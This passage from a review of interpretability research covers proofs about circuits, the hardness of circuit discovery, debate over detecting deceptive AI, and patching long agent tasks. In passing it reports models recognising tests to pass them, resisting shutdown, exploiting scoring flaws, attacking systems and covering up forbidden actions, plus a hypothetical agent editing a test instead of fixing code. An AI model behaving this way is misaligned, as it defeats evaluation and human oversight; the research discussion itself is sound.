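The main obstacle to verifying larger models already appeared in these tiny ones. The matrix that controls attention is the product of several others, and one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of it. Approximating the product by this pattern leaves only a small error. To avoid multiplying the matrices, Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each one separately. They then had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the error limit orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee useless.

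Worst-case error bounds become looser with depth. If each of 40 layers has an unexplained error of 1%, and the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and total about 6%. Without information about their directions, a proof must allow for at least 40%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical error, but the verdict would no longer be sound.

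The models also had no MLPs and lacked the rescaling step that language models use. Correctness on their task, finding the largest of four numbers, is far easier to state than most safety requirements.

### Proofs about circuits

Hadad and colleagues used existing verification software for circuit discovery. They joined a candidate circuit to a copy of the full network so that both received the same input, then ran the software to try to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set distance of each other. A proof covers all of the infinitely many images within a small numerical distance of the chosen ones.

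Across four image datasets, circuits tested only on sample images stayed close to the network throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits from an otherwise identical search that required proof of this closeness stayed close in every case and were only slightly larger. They took far longer to find, averaging about 10 minutes instead of a third of a second for handwritten digits, and about 50 minutes for small colour photographs.

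A related proof covers the choice of ablation. The software checks a circuit against a whole range of values that the rest of the network could take on nearby images, instead of setting the rest to zero or to its average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation passed this check.

These guarantees are real, but they cover only the agreement between a circuit and a network. If the network misclassifies a traffic sign, a circuit that agrees with it perfectly does too. The networks were also small, with circuits of no more than a few dozen units in most of the tests, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds another difficulty, because a harmful rewording of a prompt is not a small numerical change to it.

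### Why the search itself is hard

Faster computers may not be enough to extend such searches to large models. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work grows with the size of an MLP. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer on a particular input. Checking every subset of neurons is impractical even for a network with 300 neurons, which has about 10⁹⁰ subsets. They prove that the question is NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

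The question becomes even harder if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on every input means showing that it never disagrees with the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the question belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. They think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it.

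Practical methods avoid the difficulty by looking for a weaker kind of circuit. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that uses XOR to combine three components, which output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, leaving x₂, so the first component is enough alone. But removing any single component changes the answer, so a search that removes one at a time keeps all three. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to find a circuit that works and contains at least one essential neuron. If neurons are removed in a fixed order, a binary search finds where the behaviour breaks in about 12 checks for 3,072 neurons. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. They consider ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, well suited to finding such circuits.

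These results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this on present evidence, but they say that hardness should not discourage research, since programs often solve NP-complete problems of practical size. An older result, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), is less relevant to language models because it covers circuits that are hard even to simulate, whereas one step of a transformer is easy to run with the weights.

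### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

One convincing example, with interventions that change the deception as predicted, is enough to show that a model has a mechanism for deceiving users. Showing that it has no such mechanism requires covering every part of the model and every input on which one might operate. Adolfi and colleagues' results show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Finding a single set of neurons whose removal breaks a behaviour proves that the behaviour is fragile, but proving it robust requires ruling out every set of neurons up to the chosen size.

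Current tools leave much of a model unexamined. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, a search for a deception feature would cover about 3% of the model's concepts. The reconstruction errors that attribution graphs set aside could also contain features that the search would miss.

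In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before concluding that it contains no deception. One commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it addressed. A third objected that the understood part could also contain surprises, because features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and many individually sensible rules may combine in unforeseen ways.

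Even with complete coverage, a verifier would need an exact definition of the property it is meant to prove. For the tiny transformers, anyone can check whether the output is the largest of four numbers. "Deceptive" has no equivalent condition that a program could apply to activations. One might define it as stating what the model represents as false, but a model does that innocently when it helps write a novel, and it can mislead someone using only true statements. One might instead look for activity in a feature labelled "deception", but as Joshi and colleagues point out, a successful label predicts when a feature is active and does not confirm what the feature causes. In Anthropic's rigged-calculator test, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned deception, yet the researchers concluded that the model had not planned to deceive.

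### The dispute over detecting deception

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can become reliable enough to depend on. Few claim that it can provide proofs of safety soon.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay that safety needs evidence from inside the model, because asking a possibly deceptive model about its intentions is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He gives the company's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and separately forecasts that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will work like an MRI scan for AI, a dependable way to diagnose faults in very advanced systems. Neither would amount to verification, because a tool that detects most problems can still miss some, as a good medical scan can.

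The target date for the goal is now close. Anthropic uses these tools in its pre-release audits, but its account of what the audits missed suggests that it has not yet reached the goal. The longer-term forecast extends to the early or middle 2030s, so it is too soon to judge that one.

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that supporters of interpretability hold rival methods to a standard it can't meet either, though he once saw it as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Behavioural tests can be fooled, but interpretability has its own problems, because features overlap, tools make errors, and nobody knows how to prove that a mechanism is absent. He expects no current method to be reliable for superintelligent systems, barring breakthroughs by AI systems that do research themselves. For earlier systems, he recommends interpretability as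 one of several layers of defence.

Another layer of oversight helps only if it catches cases the others miss. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Nanda expects evidence from activations to be fairly independent of evidence from behaviour. That seems plausible when a model hides its intentions in a test, but not when the auditors never ran the relevant test, because then there are no activations to read.

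Nanda has since moved further in this direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to safety problems on which it can measure progress. Introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he likes because they are simple and work.

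Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), object on principle to the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, that nobody expects to reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and recommend studying large-scale patterns in a model's representations instead. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network has learned if it generalises well. They concede that the field's project is intractable if this conjecture is false.

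Gross and colleagues' results on tiny transformers give each side some support. One sentence can describe how the models find the largest number, as the optimists would expect. But even in a model with a single attention head, the details that sentence omits lower the shorter proofs' guarantee from over 99% to about 70%.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the more practical criticism that anything one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it, particularly countering deception. The evidence from audits is mixed. On AuditBench, the most useful tool worked only with text. In Anthropic's test with a planted motive, descriptions of activations helped only the agents that couldn't search the relevant training data. An outside auditor will often have neither the training data nor the activations.

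## Scaling to long, realistic tasks

Most of the experiments described so far used prompts that a model completes with a word or two. Many language models now work as agents that write out their reasoning, call tools such as a web browser or a code editor, read the results and continue, sometimes for hours. The Claude models that broke into real systems were working this way. Larger models and longer tasks cause different experimental difficulties, and researchers tackled model size first.

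### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

By 2023, researchers had traced circuits mainly in models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same tools on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (80 layers of 64), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Patching every head separately would take about 36 times as many runs, each with about 600 times as much arithmetic.

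The researchers used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. The table shows the accuracy of three models from the Chinchilla family when they scored either the letter or the text of the answer. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Model size | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
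| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle-sized model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to give the letter of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues studied only that last step, going from the right answer to its letter, on six topics the largest model handled well.

Because the final residual stream is a sum, the researchers could measure every component's direct effect on the correct letter's logit with one run per prompt instead of thousands of patched runs. Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

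This test is less demanding than it sounds, because components near the output can restore an answer that earlier ones computed. The 45 components are the end of the circuit, and most of what feeds into them remained unknown. When the researchers patched the components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, a result they could not satisfactorily explain.

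They looked most closely at the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right option's letter and raise its score. An earlier head, L24H18, helps by moving information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the later heads' queries. To find out what the queries and keys represent, the researchers split each into its average over prompts (q̄ or k̄) and a remainder (δq or δk):

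query · key = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

Only the last term carried significant information about which letter was right. Compressing the remainders to three dimensions did not hurt performance. In that space, the keys for the four letters form a tetrahedron, and the query tends to point towards the corner for the right answer.

This suggested that the heads represent "nth item in a list", whatever the labels are. The researchers tested this by altering the questions. Changing the punctuation between options or deleting the opening sentence made little difference. But when they replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Chinchilla did badly on the numbered questions, though, so this result is weaker evidence against the explanation than the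 one with random letters.

The researchers applied the methods to a model 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, but their explanation held fully only for the labels they had used to find it. This may be partly because the model relies on some components that don't generalise. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, and most of the 13 MLPs mainly support one or two letters. Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate it.

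### Where patching breaks on a longer task

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. After 40 tool calls and 10,000 tokens, it edits the test instead of fixing the code, and a researcher wants to know which internal states led it to do so.

Patching needs a matched prompt, with the same number of tokens and one relevant difference. If the researcher changes a word in the instructions, the agent may open a different file first, and from then on the two transcripts have no corresponding positions. She could copy the transcript up to the decision and edit one line, but the model would be reading a history that it might never have produced. The questions given to Chinchilla also differed in length, so the researchers patched only at the four answer letters and the last token, which every question has. Agents' transcripts have few such shared positions.

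The next step is to record a logit difference, but a long task has no single pair of tokens to compare. Measurement was already awkward with Chinchilla, where Lieberum and colleagues ended each prompt with an open bracket so that the model would put its probability on one token. With numbered options, they had to add up several ways of writing the same number. An agent can tamper with a test in many ways, so a person or a grading model has to judge the whole transcript. That judgment has no gradient to trace back through the model, which rules out ordinary attribution patching.

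Random sampling also makes the outcome vary between runs. If the agent edits the test in about half of its runs, comparing 100 patched runs with 100 unpatched ones gives a difference with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing this to 2 points takes about 1,250 runs in each condition. Testing every head in a model like Chinchilla would then take 6.4 million runs of the whole task. That total assumes one patch per head, but a researcher could patch each head at any of the 10,000 tokens.

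Replaying the recorded transcript avoids most of the randomness but changes the question. Let m be a component's usual activation and m* its patched one. Let R(m) be the text that the model writes when the component has activation m, and Y the probability that it edits the test, averaged over sampled texts. The total effect, Y(m*, R(m*)) − Y(m, R(m)), is the sum of two parts:

effect with the text held fixed = Y(m*, R(m)) − Y(m, R(m))

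effect through the changed text = Y(m*, R(m*)) − Y(m*, R(m))

For example, the agent might edit the test 80% of the time normally, 78% of the time when the researcher patches the component but keeps the old reasoning, and 30% of the time when the model writes new reasoning after the patch. The patch then lowers the rate by 50 points in total, 48 of them by changing the reasoning. Someone who only replayed the old transcript would see the 2-point drop and wrongly dismiss the component.

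Ablation can also understate a component's importance when the agent recovers from its mistakes. If an ablation makes the agent misread a file, the agent may notice an error message and read the file again, so the final result doesn't change. This resembles self-repair, but it happens over many steps and through the agent's environment, where a direct-effect calculation can't detect it.

Even if running the experiments took no compute, people would still have to interpret the results. At two hours per attribution graph, reading a graph for each of the 10,000 tokens would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. A researcher would instead choose a few tokens, but choosing them well requires already knowing where the important decision was made.

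### Studying decisions and whole conversations

Researchers can make an agent's behaviour easier to explain by studying a single decision. In Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents, the most informative experiments reran one decision while varying the evidence shown to the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind, where the researchers studied models that resisted being shut down and looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. Such experiments test whether something in the prompt caused the behaviour, but they do not reveal the mechanism inside the model.

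Steering still intervenes inside the model, but with much less detail about where it acts. Nanda and colleagues find an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most persuasive. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

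This experiment avoids several of the difficulties above. The researchers derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so they did not have to match long transcripts token by token. They measured a rate across many tests, so they did not need a particular logit. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. But we learn little from this result about how the model recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues also see a core difficulty in showing that such a change comes from removing awareness of the test and not from side effects of the edit. The rate started at 0%, so almost any damage to the model's good behaviour would show up as an increase.

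Another option is to learn features for larger stretches of text. In a preliminary report from June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson of Anthropic's fellowship programme describe turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which work with averages over a turn of conversation instead of individual tokens. A 500-token answer then needs one description instead of 500. But averaging can obscure important events that are brief. If a feature activates at 10 on one token and 0 on the other 499, its average is 0.02, lower than that of an unrelated feature that stays at 0.05 throughout.

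Lieberum and colleagues had reached a similar view of the trade-off after trying to describe the behaviour of the attention heads they studied in a few lines of code. They thought such descriptions might suit a rough account of a whole circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to use the underlying algebra. For instance, their code gave no clear prediction when the answer options were labelled 1, 2, C and D.

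### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can try to train a simpler model instead of simplifying the description. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many input and output connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models in which training forces most weights to be zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

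To measure the benefit, the OpenAI team trained a sparse and a dense model that predicted text about equally well. They then pruned both to find the smallest circuit that could still do each of several simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. Researchers might be able to read a circuit of 50 edges in full, for example, but only sample parts of one with 800. The team could also make the circuits as accurate as they liked by keeping more edges, so the small size does not depend on accepting a fixed error.

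For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits simpler and predictions better. This trend is encouraging, but it requires paying for a larger model whose weights are mostly zero, and ordinary AI chips gain little efficiency from zeros scattered through a matrix. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for companies to use these methods on their most capable systems.

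A sparse model could still help explain a dense one. The OpenAI team trained sparse models together with "bridges", which are linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an existing dense one. They trained the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. As with transcoders, good predictions are not enough to show that the two models share a mechanism. Researchers would have to change a variable in the sparse model, use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, and check that the dense model responds as expected.

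Sparse training mainly helps by making circuits smaller and reducing the time researchers need to read them. The 16-fold figure comes from simple tasks with clear answers. A coding agent trained this way would still write different text after each intervention, and researchers would still need a way to score the result.

### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents could do much of the work that Lieberum and colleagues found laborious. Researchers have already made some investigations systematic enough to hand over to agents, which Nanda and colleagues count among the field's successes. Cammarata wants to run experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale". Agents can propose an explanation, write and run an ablation to test it, revise the explanation, and repeat this cycle thousands of times.

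The evidence for this is strongest on narrow, checkable tasks, such as the neuron descriptions that agents wrote in the Goodfire study. Agents have done less well on open-ended investigations such as AuditBench, though newer models may do better. Agents may also recall an explanation from training instead of testing it, as GPT-5 seems to have done with the indirect-object circuit.

Small error rates also add up when an explanation has many parts. If each label has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 labels in an explanation are right is only about 36%. Automation therefore moves much of the human work from finding explanations to checking them. Tests that need no human judgement, such as predicting the result of an intervention before running it, become more valuable as the number of explanations grows.

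Another hope is that a weaker, better-understood model could explain a stronger one. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, bases this on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If that is right, a smaller model should be able to interpret a larger one's activations. The argument is weakest for anything that only the larger model represents, which may include the plans an overseer most wants to know about.

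### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

These difficulties have changed what the two best-known industry teams work on. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained the Google DeepMind team's turn to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress on the real problem. It first tries simple methods, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

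Part of the reason was disappointment with existing techniques. Nanda and colleagues say most of them struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long written reasoning. They also cite superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. Models had also begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested and exploiting flaws in how they were scored.

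Working on sparse autoencoders shaped how Nanda and colleagues judge progress. They spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say how a lower error was useful unless it reached zero. They learned more from testing predictions that could fail. For example, they had hoped that sparse autoencoder probes would work well on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. They now want to judge all interpretability research, including ambitious reverse engineering, by its results on tasks. They don't say that the ambitious work should stop, and they accept that proxy tasks can mislead. For instance, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

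Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically tried to explain fully how models work by breaking them into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after the fact. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction, not only in terms of small components.

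One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning internally, overseers have a greater need for methods that read activations. But when Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents, it trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its activation tools. Written reasoning may therefore stop being reliable evidence before investigators know how far to trust activation tools.

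Lindsey's other main reason is practical. People want to know why models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The answer often depends on what the model represented when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well placed to study that even without a complete account of the model.

### The case for understanding everything

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn will make important discoveries less likely. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that asking for results within ten years would have discouraged both men. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues answer that intermediate tests speed up long-term research too, and that they particularly value work that would pay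 off if very powerful AI arrives within two to five years.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic researchers compare interpretability methods with black-box methods on the same tasks, even though interpretability methods require more resources. Researchers then keep whatever scored well and drop work that produced understanding but no immediate gain. The paper cites natural language autoencoders as a method that falls short on both understanding and performance, partly because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. That is a real weakness, but the descriptions did help Anthropic's auditors find the faulty training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language answers.

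Cammarata disputes the pessimism. If most neurons have one main function, as the Goodfire audits suggest, researchers can study the network directly instead of building an imperfect substitute. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable, and reports similar results for neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. On this view, size is a much smaller obstacle than people feared, and researchers make progress by finding explanations of particular neurons and circuits that hold up in experiments. Cammarata places little weight on any single score for how understandable a network is.

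The idea has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest is not evidence that the theory is right. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire research but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also recalls that researchers wanted interpretability to help them anticipate new and unexpected behaviour. Describing neurons well on ordinary text does not yet show that anyone can anticipate such behaviour.

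Many researchers still worked on the older programme after the pragmatic turn began. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put pragmatic interpretability at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, and its page on *Reverse engineering* put that field at 100 to 200. These rough estimates predate Anthropic's announcement.

Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding a model's small parts will let researchers predict its behaviour over long tasks, which they can test. As one proxy task, Nanda and colleagues suggest predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Before anyone runs the edited prompts, someone who has traced the relevant neurons in a coding agent and someone who has only read its transcripts could each make predictions. If the neuron-based predictions were clearly better, particularly on tasks unlike those used to build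 the explanation, Cammarata and Nanda would both have reason to call it progress.
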